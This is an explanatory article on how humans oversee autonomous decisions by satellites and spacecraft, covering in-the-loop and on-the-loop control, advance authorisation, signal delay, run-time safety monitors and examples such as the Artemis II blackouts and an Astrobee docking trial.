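# Human oversight of autonomous decisions by satellites and spacecraft: in the loop, on the loop and authorised in advance

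## What do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop mean for spacecraft?

Satellites and space probes fly without crews. People direct them by radio from Earth, and onboard software carries out the instructions and handles whatever happens between messages. People oversee these spacecraft by approving their actions, watching them, or setting limits on them in advance. *Ensuring Responsible AI in Space and Earth Observation* (2025), a policy brief from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), recommends "human-in-the-loop for low-latency operations". For deep-space missions, where nobody can intervene in real time, it recommends "human-on-the-loop with robust safeguards".

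UNOOSA does not define the rule's terms in the brief, and whether the rule is right depends on what they mean.

*Ground control* is the people, computers and radio stations that operate a spacecraft from Earth. According to an international standard adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), their work is to keep the mission's data or services coming, do routine upkeep, recover from faults on board and manage the spacecraft's resources so that it lasts. They can reach most spacecraft only part of the time, in periods called *contact windows*. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky above a ground station in minutes, and a distant probe shares a few large antennas with other missions.

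When something goes wrong outside a contact window, a spacecraft usually enters *safe mode*, a minimal state in which it maintains its power, temperature and communication and waits for instructions. The current European standard on operating spacecraft, *Space segment operability* (2025), requires that a spacecraft be able to stay in this state for significantly longer than the ground needs to react. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations, publishes the standard. A *conjunction* is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. The word can also mean the period when the Sun is near the line between Earth and a probe and disturbs the radio link, but engineers usually call that a solar conjunction.

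### One thruster firing, three arrangements

The "loop" in these phrases is the control engineer's term for a repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. Suppose a satellite in low Earth orbit will pass close to a dead rocket stage in nine hours (a conjunction). Its onboard software calculates that firing one thruster for twenty seconds, four hours from now, would widen the gap.

With a *human in the loop*, the software sends this proposal to the ground at the next contact window and waits. An engineer checks the numbers, perhaps asks for a different burn, and sends a command, without which the thruster stays off.

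With a *human on the loop*, the software schedules the firing itself and notifies the ground. The engineer watches and can cancel the burn before it starts or cut it short. If she doesn't intervene, whether because she is satisfied or because she is away, the thruster fires.

With a *human out of the loop*, the thruster fires before anyone could have stopped it. The engineer reads about it afterwards.

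The burn is the same in each case, and the software may be too. The arrangements differ in what happens if the ground doesn't respond. With a person in the loop, the burn doesn't happen without a response, while with a person on the loop, it goes ahead. With people out of the loop, it makes no difference whether the ground responds.

The description "on the loop" therefore holds only while the engineer gets notice before the burn, has a working link and is paying attention. Without the notice or the link, she is out of the loop, even if the software hasn't changed. Around Mars, a signal and its reply together take at least three minutes. If a spacecraft there gives two minutes' notice of a burn, the engineer can't veto it, because her cancellation would arrive more than a minute late.

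UNOOSA's sentence has this problem because it puts a person on the loop in missions where real-time intervention is impossible. Strictly speaking, that person is out of the loop for any action that finishes before her reply can arrive. She can still countermand slow actions and change the spacecraft's goals and limits before the next one, which may be all UNOOSA meant. Safety then depends mostly on safeguards. UNOOSA asks that software able to change a spacecraft's state either revert to safe mode automatically or verifiably hand over to a human operator. When the operator is an hour away by radio, only the automatic safe mode helps much.

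People can also keep control of a decision through *authorisation in advance*, or pre-authorisation, which is permission given before the event for a system to take stated actions under stated conditions without asking again. In March, the engineer might agree that the satellite may fire a particular thruster for up to thirty seconds, at most twice a week, whenever the estimated probability of collision passes a set figure and enough fuel remains. These limits on states, actions and resources are the *operating envelope*. A burn in June that stays within them may happen with nobody watching, so a person is out of the loop by definition, but the burn is still under human control because a person decided in advance that it should happen. Much of the argument over autonomous spacecraft confuses being out of the loop with being out of human control.

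### Fixed rules and learned software

UNOOSA's recommendation concerns artificial intelligence, a label that covers two different kinds of software. *Fixed-rule automation* follows rules written by engineers, such as switching off an instrument if the battery voltage falls below a set value. A *learned component*, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, without anyone specifying its response to each condition.

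Much of what people call AI in orbit is fixed-rule automation. Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise*, an issue brief from the Aerospace Corporation in the United States, criticise policymakers and vendors for conflating automation, autonomy and AI. Automation is a pre-programmed response to a stimulus, while autonomy is a degree of self-sufficiency in less predictable surroundings. AI can provide autonomy, but a robot can also steer around unfamiliar obstacles using an ordinary algorithm that does not learn.

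Large constellations increasingly assess close approaches and plan avoidance manoeuvres autonomously. Frakes and colleagues report that the constellations use "classic deterministic algorithms" for this. The main reason is that there is too little data to train a model. Engineers would need to know which of many thousands of close approaches would have ended in a collision, and they have almost no record of that.

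Some spacecraft do use machine-learned components, mostly to sort images. Some Earth-observation satellites use them to choose which data to send down first when bandwidth is limited. In 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos demonstrated a sensor that looks ahead along the orbit, with software that analyses the view quickly enough to steer the next observations. A mistake in these tasks means losing a picture. Frakes and colleagues also describe satellites that use onboard cameras and AI-trained algorithms to approach and dock with other objects, where a mistake could have much more serious consequences.

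People use the label "AI" loosely when they discuss safe mode, which can be triggered without machine learning. ECSS describes onboard monitoring as checks against predefined criteria: whether a reading lies within limits, matches an expected value, or has changed by too much. Hamid Mehmood, who heads the Beijing office of UNOOSA's disaster-response programme, says in UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence and Space* that onboard AI can trigger safe mode before a fault breaks a satellite apart. A learned component might well spot some faults earlier than predefined checks would.

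The scope of UNOOSA's rule therefore depends heavily on the definition of AI. If the term means learned components, the rule misses most of the autonomous manoeuvres that satellites make today. Frakes and colleagues quote a broader definition from United States law, which describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. Read generously, this covers automatic functions that spacecraft have used for decades. The distinction between fixed rules and learned components also matters to whoever grants permission in advance. An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do with any given input. With a neural network, she has to rely on tests and on a guess about how well they resemble conditions in space.

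### Two meanings of "low latency"

A spacecraft decision involves at least two kinds of latency, or delay. *Signal delay* is the time a radio or laser signal takes to travel between spacecraft and controller. The *decision deadline* is the time between detecting a need to act and the last moment when acting still helps. "Low latency" can mean that either one is short.

UNOOSA probably uses "low-latency" to refer to signal delay. It contrasts low-latency operations with deep-space missions where nobody can intervene in real time, so the low-latency ones are presumably near enough for a quick exchange of signals. This reading is slightly uncertain because UNOOSA opens the same passage by calling space operations "time-critical", which refers to deadlines.

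*AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, uses the other meaning. It argues that space-based AI decisions take microseconds, so governance that assumes a person in the loop does not apply. It then quotes the UNOOSA sentence to support authorising AI decisions in advance within set parameters, and compares this with the automatic safety systems of nuclear power plants.

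Only half of the UNOOSA sentence can support Brookings's case for advance authorisation. The half about deep space recommends letting the machine act under safeguards, and one can stretch its reason from the spacecraft being too far away to events moving too fast. The half about low-latency operations asks for a person's approval. If "low latency" meant a short deadline, UNOOSA would be asking for that approval where there is least time to give it. Brookings may still be right, but the sentence is poor evidence.

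The microseconds figure describes how long a computer takes to reach a decision, which is different from both the signal delay and the deadline. Software might compute an avoidance burn in a fraction of a second for a conjunction that is still a day away, leaving an engineer most of a day to review it. Brookings gives no example of a spacecraft decision that has to take effect within microseconds.

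The disagreement matters in practice when a decision near Earth must be made quickly. If the valve sticks open at the end of the satellite's twenty-second burn, the thruster keeps pushing, and the satellite will be tumbling within ten seconds unless something closes a second valve upstream. The satellite is 500 kilometres above a ground station, so a signal covers the distance in less than two thousandths of a second. By UNOOSA's rule, on its natural reading, this is a low-latency operation and the software must get human approval before it acts. The engineer has ten seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and send the command, and can do so only if a contact window is open. On the Brookings view, the software closes the valve at once because somebody authorised it to do so before launch.

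European ECSS standards require an onboard function that detects a fault to trigger recovery actions suited to the mission without waiting for the ground, so in this case the satellite closes its own valve. UNOOSA's wording, applied as written, would forbid that, though this was presumably not the intent.

### Where supervisory control came from

Engineers faced both kinds of delay when they first worked out how a person might direct a distant machine without steering its every movement. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this idea in IEEE Spectrum (1967) and called it *supervisory control*. They wrote about the remote manipulator, a mechanical arm that copies an operator's hand, which nuclear laboratories already used to handle radioactive material from behind a barrier. Ferrell and Sheridan wanted to know what would happen if the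 operator were on Earth and the arm on the Moon.

With a delay in the loop, operators tend to make a small move blind, stop, wait to see the result, and then make another. The method is accurate, but each move costs one full loop delay, out and back. Roughly,

total time ≈ working time + (number of moves × loop delay).

Ferrell and Sheridan put the average loop delay to the Moon at 2.6 seconds and the minimum to Mars at 188 seconds. For a job of forty moves, the waiting adds up to under two minutes on the Moon and a little over two hours on Mars. Nobody can shorten the delay, so operators can only reduce the number of moves that need an answer from Earth. If the operator can hand over the same job in four larger pieces, the waiting on Mars falls to about thirteen minutes.

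They proposed to do this with two levels of control. A computer at the remote site would read the sensors, make simple, routine decisions and pursue a short-range goal. The operator would set a series of these goals, adjust the machine's settings and occasionally take direct control. A second computer, beside the operator, would use a model of the remote machine to show her its predicted behaviour before the real signal arrived.

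In an early experiment at their laboratory, S. G. McCandlish simulated a manipulator on a computer and had practised operators move a block from one hole to another. The operators could hand parts of the task to automatic routines. While a routine ran, they supervised the task instead of doing it, and the display stayed dark unless they asked for it. When programming errors made the routines unreliable, operators frequently called the display back up to reassure themselves that the system was still working.

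Signal delay was only one of the reasons for supervisory control. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a later history of the field, Sheridan recalls that it also had advantages without any delay, when the machine had to react faster than its distant operator could to avoid a collision or dropping an object. In tests at the Stanford Research Institute, Hill and Bliss likewise found a benefit both in tasks with a three-second delay and in tasks without one. So the founders of the method treated distance and speed as separate grounds for letting the machine act, a distinction the phrase "low latency" has since blurred.

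A decade later, the same line of work produced a scale that is the source of much of the present vocabulary. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles according to how much of the job the computer did. Their scale has ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides whether to act and whether to tell the person. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, so the human is in the loop. At level six, it informs the person in time to stop the action, so the human is on the loop. From level seven upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mostly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

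### The European scale

Spacecraft engineers in Europe use a different scale. ECSS sorts the routine operation of a spacecraft into four levels of autonomy, E1 to E4. The October 2025 edition of its standard, which replaced the 2008 edition, keeps these levels. The last column of the table below applies each level to the thruster firing.

| Level | What the spacecraft does, according to ECSS | The thruster firing |
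|---|---|---|
| E1 | Carries out the mission under real-time ground control, with limited onboard capability for safety | An engineer sends the firing command during a contact window |
| E2 | Executes operations that the ground planned and stored on board | The satellite fires at a time that the ground loaded the day before |
| E3 | Adapts to events and runs stored control procedures | The satellite detects a stated condition and runs the firing procedure |
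| E4 | Pursues goals and replans the mission | The ground asks for a safe distance; the satellite works out whether, when and how long to fire |

The scale measures whether the ground or the spacecraft makes the plan, not whether a person can veto an action, so its levels do not correspond to the three loop terms. An engineer chooses the exact second and duration of an E2 burn, but everyone is out of the loop if it happens on the far side of the Earth with no ground station in view. An E4 satellite could draw up an elaborate plan of its own and then hold it for approval, which would keep a person in the loop. A high level also does not imply learned software, since a spacecraft can plan toward a goal using only fixed rules.

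Elsewhere, the standard provides for oversight by requiring that controllers on the ground keep certain powers. They must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and in normal operation a function they have switched off stays off until they switch it on again. They must also be able to change by command the parameters that autonomous functions use, such as the threshold that triggers a response. The spacecraft must report every autonomous action of operational significance. With these powers, controllers can change what the spacecraft will do later, even if they cannot stop what it is doing now.

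ECSS treats these powers the same way for missions in Earth orbit and in deep space, though each mission tailors the general requirements. Distance does affect how many days a spacecraft must be able to operate without ground contact. For a deep-space mission, this is typically ten days plus the longest solar conjunction. ECSS also rules out any design that requires the ground to react in less than a set number of hours, whether in quiet or critical phases. Each mission chooses that number. A satellite built to this requirement cannot rely on prompt human approval to survive, even if its signal delay is only a few milliseconds.

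## When is there time for a person to approve a decision?

An approval helps only if it reaches the spacecraft in time. The software's proposal has to travel to Earth, people have to study it, and their command has to travel back. A person can therefore approve a decision only if

decision deadline ≥ round-trip signal delay + wait for contact + human time.

The decision deadline is the time within which acting still helps. The round-trip signal delay is twice the distance to the spacecraft divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The wait for contact is how long messages wait for a contact window, plus the time needed to transmit them. Human time is how long people need to understand the problem, decide, and write and check the command.

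Controllers may have to wait for contact twice, first to receive a satellite's request and then to send their approval. A satellite in low orbit stays in view of a ground station for perhaps ten minutes, so if its controllers need an hour to decide, they have to wait for the next contact to reply.

Near Earth, people usually need far more time to make and carry out a decision than a signal needs to travel. According to NASA's handbook on collision avoidance, the United States military needs 24 hours to track newly launched objects. Assessing the risk they pose to the International Space Station and, if necessary, acting on it then takes another twelve hours. A radio signal from the ground can reach the station in a few thousandths of a second.

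The table applies the inequality to seven decisions. The delays follow from distance and the speed of light. A Mars descent takes about seven minutes, and the other deadlines are illustrative.

| Decision | Decision deadline | Round-trip delay | Left for contact and people | Can a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a conjunction in low Earth orbit, with three days' warning | About 71 hours | Under 0.02 seconds | About 71 hours | Yes |
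| Aborting a docking, 2 metres out and closing at 10 centimetres per second | 20 seconds | 0.5 seconds through a relay satellite | 19.5 seconds | Only if she is already watching over a live link |
| Choosing a route for a parked lunar rover | Hours or days | 2.6 seconds | Nearly all of it | Yes |
| Stopping a lunar rover half a metre from a ditch, at 10 centimetres per second | 5 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Hardly ever |
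| Correcting a Mars landing | 7 minutes at most | 6 to 45 minutes | Under a minute at best | No |
| Closing a stuck thruster valve at Jupiter | 10 seconds | 65 to 108 minutes | None | No |
| Restarting a spacecraft at Jupiter that can survive ten days in safe mode | 10 days | 65 to 108 minutes | More than 9 days | Yes |

Distance alone does not determine whether a person can approve a decision, since approval is possible in one case at Jupiter and nearly impossible in another on the Moon. Approval fails for four reasons: the delay is long, the deadline is short, contact is lost, or the same few people face too many decisions.

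### Long delays and short deadlines

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes one way. The 188 seconds that Ferrell and Sheridan gave as the shortest loop delay to Mars is close to the one-way time. The full loop takes at least six minutes, so a forty-move job involves about four hours of waiting instead of two.

When Mars is far away, the first signal of a lander's descent reaches Earth a quarter of an hour after touchdown. When Mars is close, controllers could in principle respond in time to a problem that arose in the first few seconds, but not to a later one, so onboard software has to fly the whole descent. At Neptune, a signal and its reply take about eight hours.

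Delay also makes people work more slowly and less reliably. In *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, Mavrakis, Law and Shum review research aboard the space station in which delays of 50 seconds worsened the crew's task performance, stress and mood. A signal delayed that long one way would have travelled 15 million kilometres, about forty times the distance to the Moon. In simulated missions on Earth, longer delays also raised mission control's workload and stress, and crews sometimes failed to acknowledge commands. A planner who adds the signal delay to the time people need in a live conversation will therefore underestimate the total time.

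An approval can also arrive in time and still be wrong. When Mars is farthest from Earth, controllers see a spacecraft there as it was 22 minutes ago, and their command takes at least another 22 minutes to reach it. The Eurasia Review commentary *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* warns that the spacecraft may have moved, spent fuel or changed its configuration in the meantime. Meeting the inequality is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Old data are usually still accurate for a parked rover but useless for a tumbling probe.

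A short deadline rules out approval at any distance from Earth. A stuck valve must be dealt with in the same ten seconds whether the spacecraft is in low Earth orbit or at Jupiter. In the docking example, the engineer has twenty seconds, which is enough to press an abort button if she has been following the approach, but not enough to study a proposal.

Engineers can often give people more time to decide. In safe mode, for example, the spacecraft deals with the immediate danger by itself, and people then have days to approve the recovery. This works only where waiting is safe. As Eurasia Review points out, a rover may be able to stop and keep itself warm, but a capsule falling through the atmosphere cannot pause.

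### Lost contact: Artemis II

In April 2026, NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in the Orion spacecraft on the Artemis II mission and lost contact with them twice, both times as planned.

The first loss of contact came on 6 April. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, a running log of the flyby, records that Orion passed behind the Moon at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time and that NASA expected the blackout to last until 7:25. During those 41 minutes, Orion made its closest approach to the Moon, about 6,500 kilometres above the surface, and reached its greatest distance from Earth, about 406,800 kilometres. A signal and its reply would normally take 2.7 seconds from that distance, but a question that came up just after 6:44 had to wait about 900 times as long for an answer.

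In the recordings in NASA's *Artemis II Crew Flies Around the Moon* (2026), mission control tells the crew that they are six minutes from a 40-minute loss of signal. Because controllers knew when the blackout would start, they could decide beforehand how to handle anything they could foresee.

The second loss of contact had a different cause. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026), Orion reached the upper atmosphere at 7:53 p.m. on 10 April, travelling at 35 times the speed of sound. The heat turned the surrounding air into plasma, an electrically charged gas that blocks radio signals. NASA expected to lose contact for about six minutes and had it again at 8:00. Orion splashed down at 8:07, so it had no link for nearly half of its journey through the atmosphere.

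Orion was close to Earth by then. Judged by distance alone, re-entry would be a low-latency operation under UNOOSA's rule and require human approval, but nobody on the ground could have given it during the communications blackout. In The Space Review's *Opening the path to the lunar surface*, Rick Henfling, the flight director for re-entry, says his team wanted data so that it could advise the crew on flying the spacecraft, and had little to do without it. The blackout began and ended on schedule, which gave the controllers "the trust that the spaceship was flying itself correctly", though they could not be fully reassured until it was over.

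Orion relied on established flight control, with no AI in command. NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes this flight control as software for both automated and manual operation. The automated part can keep working when communication is lost, and the crew can take over at any time. During both blackouts, the people in Houston were out of the loop, but the astronauts could still watch and intervene. Artemis I also passed behind the Moon, but it had no crew on board to do this.

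### What relay satellites and laser links can change

A relay satellite passes messages on when the direct path is blocked. For a satellite in low Earth orbit, the wait for a ground station may exceed an hour, and a relay in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, can remove most of it. The detour adds about half a second to the round trip, which for most decisions is much better than waiting for a ground station.

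Relays near the Moon could do the same for spacecraft on its far side. Eurasia Review cites the European Space Agency's Moonlight programme and its planned Lunar Pathfinder relay as steps towards this. But relays do not prevent every interruption. NASA had switched Orion to its relay satellites by 7:15 p.m. on the day of re-entry, and the plasma still cut the link.

Laser links carry more data per second than radio. Suppose controllers want ten gigabits of images before they approve a rover's route. A radio link of two megabits per second needs 83 minutes to send them, while a laser link of two hundred megabits per second needs 50 seconds if clouds don't block the beam. The laser saves almost no time if the controllers need only a temperature reading.

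Laser light and radio waves travel at the same speed, so switching from radio to lasers doesn't shorten the delay to Mars. A Mars orbiter can give a rover more frequent contact, and a laser link can finish sending the rover's pictures sooner, but each signal still takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars.

### Too many decisions

Sometimes any one decision leaves ample time for approval, but the people responsible have too many to review. SatNews (2022) reports that a typical satellite in low Earth orbit receives hundreds of conjunction alerts a week, of which about two need detailed work by an analyst after processing and filtering.

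The number of people needed for this work is roughly

staff = decisions per week × hours per decision ÷ hours each person works per week.

If an alert takes two hours and an analyst works forty hours a week, one analyst can look after ten satellites, and ten thousand satellites would need a thousand analysts. A constellation of that size is realistic, since Brookings puts the number of satellites in orbit at about 15,000 and attributes about two-thirds of the active ones to SpaceX's Starlink constellation. The estimate is crude because alert rates vary between orbits and operators choose their own thresholds. Alerts also arrive in bursts, so a team that can handle the average week may sometimes fall behind.

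Two hours may be too little for a difficult case. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC*, by Schaus, Weber and colleagues, describes how staff at the European Space Agency (ESA) sometimes have to redesign a burn by hand until every risk is below the threshold, because a burn that avoids one object can leave the satellite too likely to hit another. In a case study published by UNOOSA, ESA reports that it needs a team of experts available around the clock, and that one fifteen-second manoeuvre interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours.

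An operator with a handful of satellites can have a person approve each manoeuvre. Operators of large constellations have increasingly given the work to software because they lacked the staff to approve every manoeuvre, even though a person would have had time to approve any single one. A faster link to the satellites would not have helped them much.

### Do decisions in orbit take microseconds?

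Brookings gives a different reason for removing the person, which is that AI-driven decisions in space take microseconds. Some onboard reactions are about that fast, most clearly protection against electrical faults. A charged particle can strike a chip and trigger a *latch-up*, a short circuit inside the chip that lasts until the power is cut. The current can destroy the chip long before a person could see an alarm. A protective switch typically limits the current within microseconds and disconnects the circuit some milliseconds later if the fault persists.

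512 Pixels' *Building Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* lists latch-ups among the faults that Orion's subsystems must survive, along with bit flips, in which a particle changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Orion's computers take longer to deal with some of these faults. According to NASA, Orion's four main flight computer modules continually compare their results. A module whose results differ from the others' stops issuing commands, resets itself, copies the current state from the others and rejoins them within 22 seconds.

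These reactions need no AI. A protective switch compares a current with a limit that an engineer chose, often without software.

Manoeuvres leave much more time for approval. For a conjunction with three days' warning, the table allows 71 hours rather than 72 because a satellite usually has to fire its thrusters before the encounter. A small push along the direction of flight shifts the opposite side of the orbit most, so a natural time for it is half an orbit before the close approach, or about 47 minutes at an altitude of 500 kilometres. The software that Schaus and colleagues describe examines burns at that point and at earlier ones.

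International Business Times reports that ESA usually gets more than 24 hours' warning of approaching debris, but once had only eight hours' notice of debris approaching Swarm Alpha, one of its three Swarm satellites. The staff had to hurry and cancel a separate, time-sensitive manoeuvre, but they still had hours to decide.

A better argument for speed is that predictions of a close approach improve as it gets nearer. In another Swarm case, ESA recalculated the risk on the day of the encounter, using tracking data less than 24 hours old, which located the debris more precisely than earlier data had. Allowing time for human approval means deciding earlier, with worse data. According to SatNews, ESA's programme for automated collision avoidance aims to shorten the time between decision and encounter, partly to reduce false alerts and partly to save work. A person could still approve these manoeuvres,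 but some of them would be unnecessary.

Near Earth, most decisions that leave no time for approval have deadlines of seconds or minutes. Brookings is right that somebody has to authorise the response beforehand in these cases.

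## What does a decision authorised in advance consist of?

The engineer's standing permission for avoidance burns isn't yet safe, because it doesn't specify how recent the tracking data must be, what the satellite should do if the thruster misfires, or when the permission ends. Eurasia Review argues that an authorisation should be more precise than "continue unless someone objects", and that software should be able to check its terms against the spacecraft's actual state.

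### A permission written out in full

The hypothetical satellite, Plover, weighs 200 kilograms and photographs the Earth from an altitude of 550 kilometres. The engineer signs this authorisation on 1 March. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Text of the authorisation |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Plover predicts a conjunction 2 to 24 hours ahead with a probability of collision above 1 in 10,000, using tracking data less than 12 hours old. |
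| Permitted action | Fire thruster A once, along or against the direction of flight, for 5 to 30 seconds. |
| Operating envelope | Altitude stays between 540 and 560 kilometres. Plover makes at most two burns in any seven days. After the burn, the probability of collision with any catalogued object over the next three days is below 1 in 100,000. |
| Protected reserves | 14 kilograms of propellant, to bring Plover down at the end of its life, and 40 per cent of the battery's charge. |
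| Decisions kept for people | Any burn to avoid a crewed spacecraft or a satellite that can itself manoeuvre; a third burn within seven days; any use of thruster B. |
| Expiry | Noon on 30 June, or at once if the flight software changes or thruster A's push differs from the prediction by more than 10 per cent. |
| Fallback | If any condition fails before the burn, do not fire, and alert the ground at the next contact. If the burn goes wrong, close both valves, stop any rotation and turn the solar panels to the Sun. |
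| Record | The tracking data, the calculated probabilities, the rule that applied, the software version, and the propellant and battery levels before and after. |
| Withdrawal | One command from the ground switches the function off and cancels any burn that Plover has scheduled or begun. The function stays off until an engineer restores it. |

The trigger and the permitted action set when the spacecraft may act and what it may do, and most of the other parts limit the damage if either is wrong. Suppose a software fault makes Plover detect dangerous conjunctions that don't exist. With two burns allowed in any seven days, it can make at most 36 before the permission expires. If a thirty-second burn uses 14 grams of propellant, the engineer can work out before she signs that the fault would waste at most about half a kilogram and leave the reserve untouched.

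She needs the reserve as well as the limit on each burn, because small permitted actions add up.

Choosing which decisions to leave to people is harder. Eurasia Review gives the example of a rover that loses track of its position. If approved checks recover the position reliably enough, the rover can resume its route within the approved corridor, since that is still the job people gave it. Driving onto ground that nobody has assessed, using up an emergency reserve or doing something irreversible may need a new permission. A permission can also be too narrow. A rare geological event may end before a reply can arrive from Earth, so Eurasia Review recommends that mission designers authorise some kinds of opportunistic observation beforehand, along with the resources they are expected to use.

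Operators can withdraw a permission only when they can contact the satellite. If the engineer discovers in May that the probability calculation is faulty, Plover may make another burn before the next contact window. A permission can expire without contact, so it should have an end date even when nobody doubts it.

### When safe mode is not safe

Plover's fallback before a burn is to do nothing. This leaves it with a chance of collision somewhat above 1 in 10,000, which an operator can usually tolerate for one encounter, and ground controllers may still step in.

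Doing nothing was also safe for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, *LeLaR*, 2025). If an experiment in turning the satellite went wrong, the onboard computer would stop commanding the motors and let InnoCube drift. InnoCube has solar panels on each of its long sides, so it collects more power than it uses even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on only one side might drain its battery while tumbling.

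During a docking, falling back to safe mode could cause a collision. A spacecraft 20 metres from a space station, closing at 0.5 metres per second, will hit it in 40 seconds if it enters safe mode and shuts off its thrusters. The spacecraft has to brake first, then back away to a distance where it can wait. In the last few centimetres, at very low speed, completing the docking may be safer than firing thrusters towards the station.

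A spacecraft can pause at even fewer points during a descent. Eurasia Review recommends that a capsule's onboard software keep guiding and stabilising it in the atmosphere, reject invalid inputs and follow contingency plans that engineers have already qualified. A lander hovering on its engines can't switch them off or hover for long, so its fallback may be to land on the best ground within reach. An authorisation for such a mission needs a separate fallback for each phase of the flight.

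### How a run-time monitor works

Something on board has to enforce the authorisation. Engineers often use a *run-time monitor*, a simple, separately checked program that blocks or replaces another program's commands when they would take the spacecraft outside the operating envelope. Some aircraft use a similar arrangement to pull up automatically before they hit the ground. The method is also called run-time assurance or safety filtering. Kerianne Hobbs of the US Air Force Research Laboratory was lead author of an introduction to it in IEEE Control Systems Magazine.

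The monitor repeats a short cycle, perhaps once a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command. Engineers treat this controller as untrusted, because they can't fully verify it.
2. The monitor predicts the spacecraft's position and speed at the next check if it carries out the command.
3. The monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still keep the spacecraft within the envelope from that predicted state.
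4. If so, the command goes to the thrusters. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step matters most. A spacecraft can be well inside its envelope and already be moving too fast to stay there.

Take the docking spacecraft again, closing at 0.5 metres per second, and suppose its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second. Then

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 0.5² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 12.5 metres.

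The spacecraft also keeps moving until the braking starts. If the backup takes 2 seconds to react, this adds 1 metre, for a total of 13.5 metres. If a person has to approve the braking and takes 60 seconds, it adds 30 metres, for a total of 42.5 metres.

Now suppose the spacecraft is 14.2 metres from the station and the main controller proposes to speed up for one second. The spacecraft can still stop in time, since it needs 13.5 metres. After speeding up for a second, it would be 13.7 metres away, moving at 0.51 metres per second, and would need 14.0 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command. If the controller had proposed to coast, the spacecraft would have been 13.7 metres away and still needed 13.5, so the monitor would have allowed it.

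Engineers can use the same calculation to set a speed limit. Ten metres out, a spacecraft with the 2-second backup can safely approach at up to 43 centimetres per second. If it had to wait 60 seconds for approval, the limit would be 15 centimetres per second. So a mission can sometimes keep a person in the loop by flying slowly, though the approach then takes longer.

A real monitor needs a few more terms. A spacecraft that always had to be able to stop short would never dock, so the envelope must allow contact at a low speed, such as 5 centimetres per second. The monitor must also allow for measurement errors. If the speed reading may be 2 centimetres per second too low and the distance reading half a metre too long, braking has to start about 15 metres out instead of 13.5. Stopping distance also depends on the thrusters. If they are 20 per cent weaker than expected, the spacecraft needs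 15.6 metres to stop, not counting the reaction time. Wide margins protect against measurement errors and weak thrusters, but they also make the monitor interrupt good approaches.

### A failed docking on the space station

*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a small docking trial in which a backup had to take over. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that uses electric fans to fly around inside the station. The team, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, replaced the robot's usual controller with a neural network trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a reward. The training rewarded the simulated robot for approaching a target position and penalised it for moving too fast.

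On 27 May 2025, the network had about seven minutes to fly Astrobee through eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned and moved to a point in front of the dock, but its first docking attempt failed. Onboard software detected a position error above a preset limit and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then started a second attempt, and Astrobee docked during a loss of signal, when nobody on the ground could have stopped it.

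The fallback worked, though under easy conditions. The software compared the robot's current error with a limit and, as far as Chapin and colleagues describe it, made no prediction. That suits a small robot that can hold its position with fans. But a limit that trips only after the error has appeared could leave the spacecraft in the docking calculation too little room to brake.

Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the failure, but suspect that the station's movement confused Astrobee's estimate of its own position. Both the standard controller and the backup rely on that estimate. If they are right, the backup was affected by the same fault it was meant to handle, and happened to cope with it. A backup with its own sensors would be a stronger safeguard.

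### Why learned components are harder to bound

Engineers are interested in learned controllers partly because preparing operations without them takes so much work. Chapin and colleagues report that a skilled operator needs hours to days to generate and verify a single operation of the robotic arm on one planned satellite-repair spacecraft. They expect to train a network for a new task in minutes to hours. But it is harder to predict what the network will do.

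One reason is that conditions in space can differ from those in training. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well within the range of their training examples but badly outside it. To widen that range, the researchers trained InnoCube's controller on simulated satellites whose resistance to turning varied by up to 15 per cent either way. In orbit, the satellite had problems that the simulation lacked. Its *reaction wheels*, spinning wheels that turn the satellite the opposite way when they change speed, sometimes didn't respond for up to 20 seconds after starting, and their measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The network coped with both problems, but nobody could have predicted that from its training.

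Radiation can also change a network after testing. Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) assume in *Glass Box at Orbit* that particles flip about one bit in 100,000 each day in a certain type of memory at an altitude of 550 kilometres. A 512-kilobyte network, the largest they allow, would then suffer about 40 flips a day without protection or repair. Damage to an ordinary program may well crash it, which the spacecraft can detect, but a network with a few wrong weights still produces an answer. This problem is probably the easiest to deal with. A finished network's weights don't change in normal use, so the computer can check them against a stored checksum and reload a clean copy if they have changed.

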